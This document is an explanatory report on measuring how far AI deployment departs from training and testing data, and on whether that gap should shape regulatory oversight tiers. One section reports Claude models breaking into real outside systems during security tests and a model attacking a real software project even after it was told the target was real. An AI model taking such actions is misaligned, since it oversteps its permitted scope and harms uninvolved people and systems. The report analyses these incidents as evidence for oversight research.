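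The method assumes that the true answers differ from the program's no more than the critic's answers do. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that any such bound needs some assumption. A hospital with its own definition of pneumonia could violate the assumption without any visible change in the films. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how well the disagreement is estimated, and a poorly trained critic that finds too little disagreement would make the bound too low. A regulator could still ask for the bound as a warning sign, as long as nobody treated it as proof of safety.

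### Flagging one unfamiliar input

All these distances compare whole datasets, but a system that has to decide whether to answer or hand over to a person needs a test of whether each input is unfamiliar. If a screening programme moves to a clinic where most patients belong to a group that was a small part of the training data, the dataset has shifted even though no individual image is unusual. Koch and colleagues point out that conventional outlier detectors are unsuitable for such changes. Conversely, one photograph of a dog among 10,000 chest X-rays barely changes the distance between datasets, yet the program should refuse to diagnose it. A dataset distance could therefore inform a tier criterion or a reassessment trigger, but an operating limit needs a check on each input, as leverage provides for chemical models.

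*Out-of-distribution detectors* measure this gap for neural networks, and most work in one of two ways. Confidence-based detectors use the probabilities a classifier assigns to its possible answers. If a program that sorts cats from dogs gives "cat" 0.97, the input passes, but if it gives "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, the detector flags it. Feature-based detectors use the classifier's internal numbers. One common version finds the centre of the training examples for each class and measures how far the new input lies from the nearest centre, adjusting for how widely the examples spread in each direction. For both types, engineers choose a cut-off, often one that lets through 95 percent of familiar inputs.

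Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence nor feature distance measures what users want to know, which is whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Low confidence means that none of the program's known answers scores clearly above the others, and distant features mean that the program's internal numbers are unusual. A program trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals. A blurred photograph of a real cat may get a low confidence score even though the training data contained many like it.

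In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks grouped dogs with cats because its training had never required it to tell them apart. A feature-based detector separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Across 14 larger image models, confidence-based detectors with the usual 95 percent cut-off missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average.

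Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection in most cases, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy images. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to that class's training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. Detection improved with model size, but slowly. Even with a model trained on internet-scale data, over 5 percent of the possible detection performance was out of reach for any method that uses the model's features.

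Flawed detectors can still be useful. A hospital cares more about whether the diagnosis is right than about where the film came from, and a program that hands over every case it is unsure about will avoid some mistakes, whether or not the cases are familiar. Li and colleagues argue that in many settings a system should cope with mild changes, such as images from another hospital, and not just flag them. But handing over unsure cases misses the unfamiliar inputs that the program answers confidently, which are the cases where an operating limit most needs a detector.

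### Whether detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether better algorithms could in principle solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the best performance its type of model allows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this when the combinations are unrestricted, except with trivial types of model.

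One reason is that inputs a program should reject can look the same as inputs it should accept. Suppose developers train the X-ray program on adults and want it to reject children. Some films of 17-year-olds look exactly like films of adults. Whether it is better to accept or reject such films depends on how many teenagers the hospital sends, and developers cannot learn that from the training data.

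Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove that, for ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find favourable practical cases, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style, and conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

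Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They observe that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the negative theoretical results. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, which requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, which lets the amount vary. Several of these results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. This only partly helps a regulator, since it may be impossible to say in advance how much data a particular developer needs. Most of the favourable conditions also restrict what data can appear, and nobody can impose such restrictions in an open environment.

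### Language models and agents

All these methods need a sample of the training data, or at least a description of it, and outsiders seldom have either for a large language model. Even with full access, an examiner would have to decide what counts as training. For example, a model may have been trained on thousands of articles about surgical robots but never on controlling one, and examiners could disagree about whether its training covers surgery.

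There is also no agreed measure of similarity between requests. "Draft a will under English law" and "Draft a will under Scots law" differ by one word, but the right answers differ in substance. Translated into Basque, the first request shares hardly any words with the original, but a correct answer would have the same legal content. A kernel based on vocabulary would rate the first pair as close and the second as distant, while one based on subject might do the reverse. Choosing the right kernel requires knowing what makes the model fail.

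Detectors also perform poorly on text, even on a narrow task. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 96 percent of familiar pairs, but confidence-based detectors missed more than 95 percent of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92 percent from another.

For open-ended use, developers also lack the deployment data needed for the comparison. A distance between datasets measures the gap for future use only if the deployment sample represents that use. A developer can collect a month of requests to a chatbot, but next month's users may want something else, and attackers look for requests unlike earlier ones. With agents, the inputs also depend on the agent's own actions. The page an agent reads at step 20 depends on the link it chose at step 19, so a new version of the agent will receive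 different inputs even if the web stays the same. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible paths, so no developer can guarantee that a sample of past runs represents future ones.

A company could still train a domain classifier to tell January's requests from June's, or the developer's test questions from its own customers' questions. The Amazon experiment shows that simple word counts can be enough to compare texts. The first comparison would measure change over time and the second would measure how far deployment goes beyond the developer's tests, but neither would measure how far deployment goes beyond training.

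### What a regulator could audit

Test coverage and a stated scope are together the best substitute for measuring the gap directly, because an auditor can compare them with each other and with records of use. Suppose a developer offers an assistant for Scottish tenants and reports 2,000 test questions, of which 1,200 are about deposits, 780 about repairs and 20 about evictions. The auditor finds from a housing charity's records that 10 percent of real questions are about evictions. Even if the assistant answered all 20 eviction questions correctly, its true error rate on evictions could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The auditor can require more tests on evictions, or have the charity refer those questions to a person, without knowing anything about the training data.

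An auditor could add a domain classifier, as long as the regulator specified its design and the sample sizes. If the classifier's error in telling test questions from real ones is 0.2 on 1,000 questions it was not trained on, the distance is 1.2, give or take 0.1. This would give the auditor a reason to look at what separates the two sets, though it would not prove that the assistant fails on the real questions. The difference might be trivial, such as greetings at the start of real messages, or a whole topic that the tests missed.

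Both checks depend on honest and complete records. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often holds the fullest account of how people use a system and has an interest in the result. They propose an "evaluation contract" that sets out the assumptions behind a claim before anyone treats operating data as evidence for it. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" that also specifies what happens if the evidence falls short, such as a narrower permitted use or a review of past decisions. They warn that a person can be well represented on every recorded feature and still differ in circumstances that nobody recorded. Neither counting test cases by topic nor measuring any distance can reveal such a gap.

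Summaries of training data are much weaker evidence. An auditor could confirm that a summary exists and perhaps compare parts of it with the developer's files. But a Scottish charity could not learn from a line such as "public web pages in 40 languages" whether the model was trained on Scottish tenancy law or only on English law. A summary is most useful for identifying what the training data lacks. If it lists no text in Gaelic, the charity has good reason to test the model on Gaelic questions before relying on its answers.

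Expert scoring would rate the environment, as the ALFUS framework does for robots. Two panels could separately score a web agent's environment on whether strangers can supply input, how often the content changes, and whether anyone can list the possible events. An auditor could check how closely the panels agree and ask them to explain large differences. Only this one of the four substitutes works before there are any tests or records of use, and the developer only has to provide an accurate description of where the agent will operate. But, like ALFUS, it rates the environment rather than the coverage gap.

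## Does a larger gap lead to more failures?

AI systems often do worse outside the conditions they were trained on, but the size of the gap is a poor predictor of how much worse. What has changed usually matters more, and the same change can make one model much worse and hardly affect another. The best evidence comes from medicine and image recognition, where researchers have run the same model in several places and counted its mistakes.

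### A sepsis model at several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

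*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. Part of the model's shortfall at the new site was therefore concept shift. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition imprecise.

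Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, ranging from slightly worse than chance to good.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first.

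| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of scored sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Local data may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also changed the algorithm, and nobody tested the new version without fine-tuning.

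Performance still varied a lot between hospitals after each had added its own patients to the training data. Wong and colleagues point out that Michigan and Oregon are specialist referral centres, where patients are sicker and more sepsis begins after admission. Such cases are harder to predict, even for a model trained on them.

The cut-off scores varied even more. If Michigan had copied Emory's 37, it would have missed some of the patients that a cut-off of 14 catches. Epic set the limit in the last row of the table because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. The other figures leave out the patients this limit excludes. If we count them as missed, the alert catches about 42 of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan and 54 at Emory.

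### A shortcut in the pneumonia films

Differences between hospitals can also mislead a model during training. Zech and colleagues, whose network could tell NIH films from Mount Sinai films almost perfectly, trained pneumonia detectors on films from one or both hospitals and tested them at a third in Indiana. These are the AUROC scores:

| Trained on | New films from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
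|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Scores fell significantly in three of the five moves. The lack of a significant drop in the other two is only weak evidence that performance held up, because the Indiana films included just 39 cases of pneumonia. The NIH model's true score at Indiana could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81.

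Most of the apparent loss in the last row, the largest in the table, comes from an inflated score on the combined test. Pneumonia was about thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai films as in the NIH films, so ranking films by hospital alone, without using the images, would score 0.861 on that test. The jointly trained model could use the same shortcut. Within each hospital, where the shortcut doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is no worse than its scores within those two hospitals.

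To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the model's score on the combined test from both hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not. The difference in rates was therefore enough to make the model's test score misleading.

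Performance can fall further across a gap that looks much smaller. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that recognises COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It scored 0.76 on the first group of patients and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, over partly overlapping dates. That drop of 0.09 is larger than the NIH model's drop at Mount Sinai, but the tasks differ, and one explanation the team examined was chance in how they split the first group.

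### Better models usually stay better

Comparisons between a few hospitals cannot show whether there is a general pattern, so researchers use collections such as WILDS, which contains ten datasets with real changes of place, time or equipment. In one, developers train on photographs of wild animals from some automatic cameras and test on photographs from others. In another, they train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and test on images from 2016 to 2018. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that cope well with artificial changes lose substantial accuracy on such data.

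Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar and shifted data. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on axes stretched near 0 and 100 percent, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For the satellite images, the line explained 98 percent of the variation among 162 models. Old and new types of model fell on the same line, and more training data moved a model along it.

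The line generally lies below the one where both accuracies are equal, so models do lose accuracy. If the gap lowers every score by half a unit on the stretched scale, a model that is right on 90 percent of familiar cases will be right on about 78 percent of shifted ones. A model at 95 percent will fall to about 87, and one at 99 percent to about 97. The three models face the same gap but lose about 12, 8 and 2 points.

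This finding comes from comparing many models across one fixed gap, so it cannot show whether a larger gap causes more failures than a smaller one. It does suggest that testing two models on familiar data can help a buyer predict which will do better in a new setting.

One of the clearest exceptions is medical. Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, contains images of breast tissue, and the task is to find tumours in slides from a hospital absent from the training set. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is no better than chance, to 95 percent on the new hospital's slides.

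A distance calculated from the slides alone would be the same for all those models, so it could not predict which of them fail. A distance based on each model's internal representations might do better. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this idea on radar images. For 50 versions of a model, it compared accuracy with the share of images whose representations were close to those of the training data. The correlation was significant on only one of the four datasets, where it was weak (0.30 to 0.36).

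### When a better score makes things worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same tissue slides more closely. They took ten pretrained networks, retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, and plotted each network's results separately. In nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on familiar slides did worse on slides from the new hospital. They found similar patterns, to different extents, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern partly by comparing only fully trained models and putting different networks on one plot.

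Shortcuts can produce this effect. For example, one hospital might use portable X-ray machines only for patients too ill to leave their beds, while another uses them for everyone. If a program tested at the first hospital treats an X-ray from a portable machine as a sign of pneumonia, relying more on that shortcut will raise its test score but worsen its results when it is used at the second.

The size of the shift does matter in Teney and colleagues' account. They associate mild shifts with the familiar pattern, where both accuracies rise together, and some severe shifts with the reverse, where one rises as the other falls. They also describe shifts so severe that no model does well. But the pattern reverses when a clue that predicts the answer in one place misleads in another, and that can happen between films that look much alike.

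Newer work mostly supports the counterexamples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the two accuracies move in opposite directions. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the straight line often results from averaging over very different cases. Salaudeen and colleagues searched the shifted test sets for groups of cases where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and they report that such groups sometimes made up more than half of a test set.

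MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that the team separated out examples that are difficult to classify. Without that step, the result could have reflected only hard cases, because a search for failures will always find some. The groups also shared recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The benchmarks may make models look more reliable than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks where accuracy on new data rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy on new data without labels, finds that these methods fail where particular groups of cases carry strong shortcuts. A regulator who relied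 on such predictions would therefore get the least help in the most dangerous cases.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that standard benchmarks are not challenging enough for large pretrained models, possibly because the models' original training data already included similar images. If so, good results on "unfamiliar" data may show only that the gap was measured without counting that original data.

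### Error guarantees that did not transfer

A system can also limit its mistakes by declining to answer when it is unsure. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose how sure it must be. The developer runs the system on examples with known answers and looks for a confidence cut-off that, with high probability, keeps the error rate on the questions it answers below a target. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

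Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set cut-offs for language models on one dataset and then used them on another. One task, finding names of people and places, moved from news reports to social media posts or Wikipedia. The other, answering questions, moved from trivia to questions people had typed into Google. The models missed the target error rate of 10 percent in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, a model declined to answer almost everything.

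This looks like strong evidence that distance breaks guarantees, but the models were making far too many errors for the target even before the move. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of cases if it answered them all, and the target is α. If it answers a share p, its wrong answers among those must be at most αp. At worst, it would have been wrong on every case it declined, which adds 1 − p. So

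μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The left side of the second inequality is the share it must decline, however good the method. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

| Move | Error before the move | Error after | Must decline after the move, at least | Error among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media | 33% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
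| News to Wikipedia | 33% | 47% | 41% | 34% |
| Trivia to Google questions | 45% | 81% | 79% | 52% |

The second and third columns give the error rate if the model answers everything. That rate was already above 30 percent on the original data, where the model would have had to decline at least a quarter of the news items. Kotte reports no usable guarantee at the 10 percent target for any of the four Qwen models on the original news or trivia data. Those models account for 11 of the 16 transfers, so most of the failures started without a sound guarantee.

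Moving to a new dataset raised the error rate in every row. But every new dataset had an error rate of at least 40 percent, and Kotte did not test one that was equally different but easier. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of difficulty. Kotte attributes the failures to difficulty relative to the target.

Another of Kotte's experiments supports that reading. It used the same dataset but included the harder examples up to three times as often. The share of set-ups that missed their target rose from 8 to 56 percent, although the models received no new kind of input.

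Kotte also tested a monitor that declines to answer whenever it cannot confirm that errors are under control. This monitor never missed the target in the 16 transfers, but it needs the correct answer for every case, including those it declined. A hospital that checks only the diagnoses its program gives would not have the correct answers for the cases the program declined.

### Distance and catastrophic risk

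Most of these studies count ordinary mistakes, but regulators worry most about rare disasters. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a long conceptual paper about human extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state that there is no general monotonic relation between an unspecified distance from the training data and the risk of catastrophe, so a greater distance could mean a lower risk. They neither prove nor test this claim.

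The size of a change in the data does not determine how much harm it does. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest films, and half of them now come from a new scanner that makes them brighter but doesn't affect the program's accuracy. No patient is worse off. At another hospital, only 10 films in 10,000 are new, but they show a torn artery that the program always reports as normal. The first change affects 500 times as many films, but the second could kill ten people while lowering average accuracy by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

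The upper limits on error that Ben-David and colleagues proved rise with the distance between training and deployment, but a higher limit only means that more errors are possible. The rising limits may be why people expect errors to increase steadily with distance.

The argument applies only to an unspecified distance, so it leaves room for one chosen for a particular task. Chemists can test whether toxicity predictions get worse as such a distance grows, and on average they do. No one can run that test for catastrophes, because there are no records to compare.

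Sienicki and Sienicki add that interactive systems need a broader assessment. An agent's permissions, the feedback it gets, and the people and programs around it can all change. Measuring the distance between two fixed sets of inputs misses most of these changes.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and unfamiliar choices

General-purpose models have become much better at tasks they have not seen before. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player must work out. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

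So a task's unfamiliarity predicted failure in March but had largely stopped doing so by November. This may be partly because developers trained on similar puzzles once the test was public, which would have narrowed the gap. The perfect score also came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the same puzzles with the standard set-up, so changing the surrounding software lowered its score by about 30 points.

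Solving a new puzzle shows that a model is capable, but not that it will behave as its developers intended in a new situation. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which they had to act themselves. Training on cases like those in the test also improved test scores, but not results on separate audits.

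The advice training carried over to different situations, but training on near copies of the test did not help with the audits, even though giving advice is further from the test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger gap led to more failures. The most likely explanation is that the advice training taught reasons that apply widely, while the near copies taught the model how to handle one kind of question.

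Such success is not typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues describe particular methods that worked on older models, while Lindsey describes a wider range of attempts. An assessor can therefore be less confident that a model's good conduct in tests will carry over to new situations than that its skill will.

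### A test environment that was not closed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet without the operators' knowledge.

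The break-ins succeeded, so the models did not fail for lack of skill. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In a sealed environment, the same actions would have harmed nobody and might have counted as a good test result.

The false description was part of the problem, but correcting it might not have been enough. In a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This suggests that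 the problem was more the model's failure to act on what it knew than the unfamiliarity of the situation.

These cases show that an operator's description of an environment can be wrong, in which case any measure of openness based on it would be wrong too. We can't tell from them how often open environments lead to failure, because nobody has published a count of comparable tests that went well.

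### Which gaps predict failure

A gap is a good predictor of failure when it changes something the system's answers depend on. If a shortcut stops working, the system loses the accuracy the shortcut gave it. If a new site defines the correct answer differently, some of the old answers become wrong. A harder mix of cases raises the error rate even when no new kinds of case appear. Cut-off scores are especially fragile, for both sepsis and the edema films at Stanford.

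Unusual-looking inputs are a much weaker sign of failure, as is software's ability to tell the new data from the old. Distance from the training data is most useful for predicting failures in narrow models with well-chosen descriptors. The newness of a task no longer reliably predicts that a general model will fail at it, but a new situation is still a reason to doubt that the model will behave as it did in training.

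Openness is more about who an error could affect and how much the tests have left out than about how often the system errs. It should therefore be judged separately from the coverage gap.

The changes that best predict failure are often the hardest to see in the inputs. The same sepsis alert needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, and researchers could learn this only by comparing its scores with patient outcomes at each hospital.

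## Should the gap help set the level of oversight?

Regulators always set priorities, whether or not they mean to. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, the regulation scholar Julia Black recalls a legal-services regulator that found its staff spent most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside. The alternative to risk-based regulation is one rule for everybody, like a speed limit that stays the same in sun and ice. Black says such rules cost little to write and enforce, but they cover things that pose no real risk and miss things that do.

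Rules should use the coverage gap if it helps regulators make better decisions than they could from purpose and severity alone, by enough to justify the extra work. This test is hard to meet because a gap predicts failure only when deployment differs from training in something the system's answers depend on. The answer can differ between the four places where a rule can use coverage, since a fact that is a poor criterion for assigning tiers may still be a good operating limit.

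### Probability and severity

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that the EU AI Act relies on a closed list of uses when it should assess the risk of each system. Tools that can do little harm are classed as high-risk because of the sector they serve, and their providers must argue for an exemption. But a robot that talks with elderly people in care may escape the high-risk tier because it is not a medical device. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported Ebers's paper, though half of the paper's complaint is that the Act regulates too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time and left the demands on high-risk systems excessive.

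Ebers writes about harm in general, but the argument extends to coverage. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a coverage gap is evidence about the probability. Suppose two companies sell sepsis alerts, and one has tested its alert in forty hospitals while the other has tested in one. A regulator with only a few inspectors would do better to send them to the second company, but a list of uses puts both alerts in the same tier.

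The main objection is that severity should come before probability. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), the Act implicitly takes a "severity-first" approach, in which legislators first picked out uses that could do grave harm and probability matters only afterwards. Multiplying severity by probability can lead to different priorities. Suppose a dam controller causes €10 million of damage once in 10 million uses, and a shopping assistant wastes €50 once in every 10 uses. The expected loss per use is €1 for the dam controller and €5 for the shopping assistant, so a regulator who multiplied would examine the shopping assistant first, while a severity-first regulator would start with the dam controller.

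Severity-first rules also save effort, because probabilities are hard to estimate and a regulator who has already set aside the harmless systems has fewer to estimate. A rule that started with the coverage gap would flag a music recommender that had just launched in a new country before the regulator had checked whether it could hurt anyone.

This objection limits the use of coverage but does not exclude it, because a rule that considers severity first can still consider probability second. Gasiola and colleagues read the exemptions in Article 6(3) as allowing a system on the high-risk list to leave that tier if it is unlikely to do harm. Those exemptions currently depend on the system's task, but the European Commission notes that it can add or change the conditions by delegated act, without new legislation. Coverage could therefore help set a tier, provided regulators consider it only for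 systems whose errors would be serious.

Ebers also demands that the law regulate applications and not technologies, which a coverage criterion could easily fail to do. A hand-coded triage program has no training data, so a criterion based on training coverage would not apply to it, even though it could be as untested at a new clinic as a neural network. A fair criterion would have to use test coverage, which applies to both.

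### Uses that no list foresaw

The case for coverage is stronger for agents, since their users keep finding new things for them to do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's high-risk status depends on its application domain, not its architecture. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) objects that an agent's risks often emerge when someone moves it to a new setting or gives it new tools, which may have little to do with its intended purpose. The risk then rises without any change in the legal duties.

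In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. The first attempt lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its purpose had not changed, but a regulator who looked at test coverage would have had a reason to check the second office, even if vending machines were not on a list of uses that need oversight.

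But the losses were trivial, and nobody would want an outside audit of every office shop that changes its address. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a difference between training and use does not by itself establish failure. Suppose 1,000 systems enter new settings in a year and 50 of them will do serious harm. A novelty check flags 40 of those 50, along with 380 of the 950 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged systems would do serious harm. If each flag brings a full set of upper-tier duties, 380 firms would have to meet those duties needlessly.

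Officials might make this worse. Black observes that each division of a regulator tends to call its own field high-risk because that attracts resources, and that officials become even more cautious because they fear something going wrong while they are in charge. Almost every deployment is new in some respect, so officials could almost always find a reason to move a system up a tier if they wanted to.

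If duties depend on the developer, regulators don't have to measure novelty. Gardhouse and colleagues cite recent laws in California and New York that place heavier obligations on large developers, whatever their models are for. This covers unforeseen uses of those developers' models, but it doesn't cover a capable agent from a small company.

Novelty works much better as a reason to reassess a system than as a criterion for setting its oversight tier, because a mistaken flag then leads to a short review instead of years of extra duties for the firm. In the shop experiment, reviewers might have checked whether customers at the new office were likely to try to trick the agent, and whether it could spend more money than the shop had. A novel deployment could also start in a temporary tier, much as medical devices without a predicate start in the FDA's Class III.

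### Accurate systems that still do harm

Some of the most serious complaints about AI apply even when training covers deployment well. Suppose an employer trains a hiring tool on 200,000 of its past applications and uses it for the same jobs in the same towns. The coverage gap is close to zero, but if the managers who rated past employees favoured men, the tool will favour them too, and more data of the same kind will make it copy the managers more closely.

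Mukundan and colleagues describe a further risk, that people can misinterpret accurate predictions. A tool may accurately predict how long employees stay in a job, but an employer who takes a low score as evidence of a lack of diligence and rejects the applicant is relying on an untested conclusion, since people also leave because of poor conditions or better offers. Similarly, arrest records reflect where the police were looking as well as who broke the law, so even a model that predicted arrests perfectly in every district would not measure how dangerous anyone is.

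Scholars disagree about whether risks to fundamental rights can be sorted into tiers. Ebers, following the legal scholars Yeung and Bygrave, argues that an activity either violates a fundamental right or does not, so a sliding scale from trivial to serious is misleading. Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already rank such harms when they weigh one right against another. They cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. Their reply is convincing on this point, since a court that can set damages can also rank harms. But neither argument depends on how closely the data in use resemble the training data, so on either view coverage cannot replace the application domain in setting the level of oversight.

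A large gap can still count against a system. Mukundan and colleagues argue that when an institution justifies an intrusion by its benefits, any benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as evidence supports that inference. For example, a welfare office might justify using an AI tool for intrusive fraud checks because the checks save money. If nobody has tested the tool on self-employed claimants, the office cannot assume that the checks save money among them, so its case for checking them is weaker. Even if the tool had been well tested on this group, the checks might still be too intrusive to justify.

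Poor coverage can be a reason to raise a system's tier, but good coverage should not lower it if the harm comes from the use itself. A well-tested sepsis alert might be given lighter duties because it harms patients mainly by being wrong, but a well-tested hiring tool should not be, because it can harm applicants even with a perfect score on its own test. The gap can still help set operating limits and the data duties within a tier, since neither excuses a firm from the duties that come with its domain.

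### Legal certainty before sale

The best argument for basing tiers on purpose is that a provider knows what its product is for before selling it. A distance between datasets is easier to dispute because it depends on the choice of classifier, and it also changes over time. Suppose the upper tier begins at a distance of 1.0, and measurements are accurate to within 0.1. A system that scores 0.95 in March and 1.05 in April may not have changed, yet its provider would now need an outside audit that takes months to arrange, and the score might be back to 0.95 by then.

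Classifying AI by purpose is less certain in practice than its defenders suggest. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not firmly classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from 2023, before the Act took its final form, so the figure may be lower now. But some cases are still hard to classify. An agent that trains a company's staff on the job may or may not count as vocational training. An agent that analyses leases may come close to evaluating evidence for a judge if someone uses it in a lawsuit. Official guidance on classification has also been slow. It was due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the draft appeared in May.

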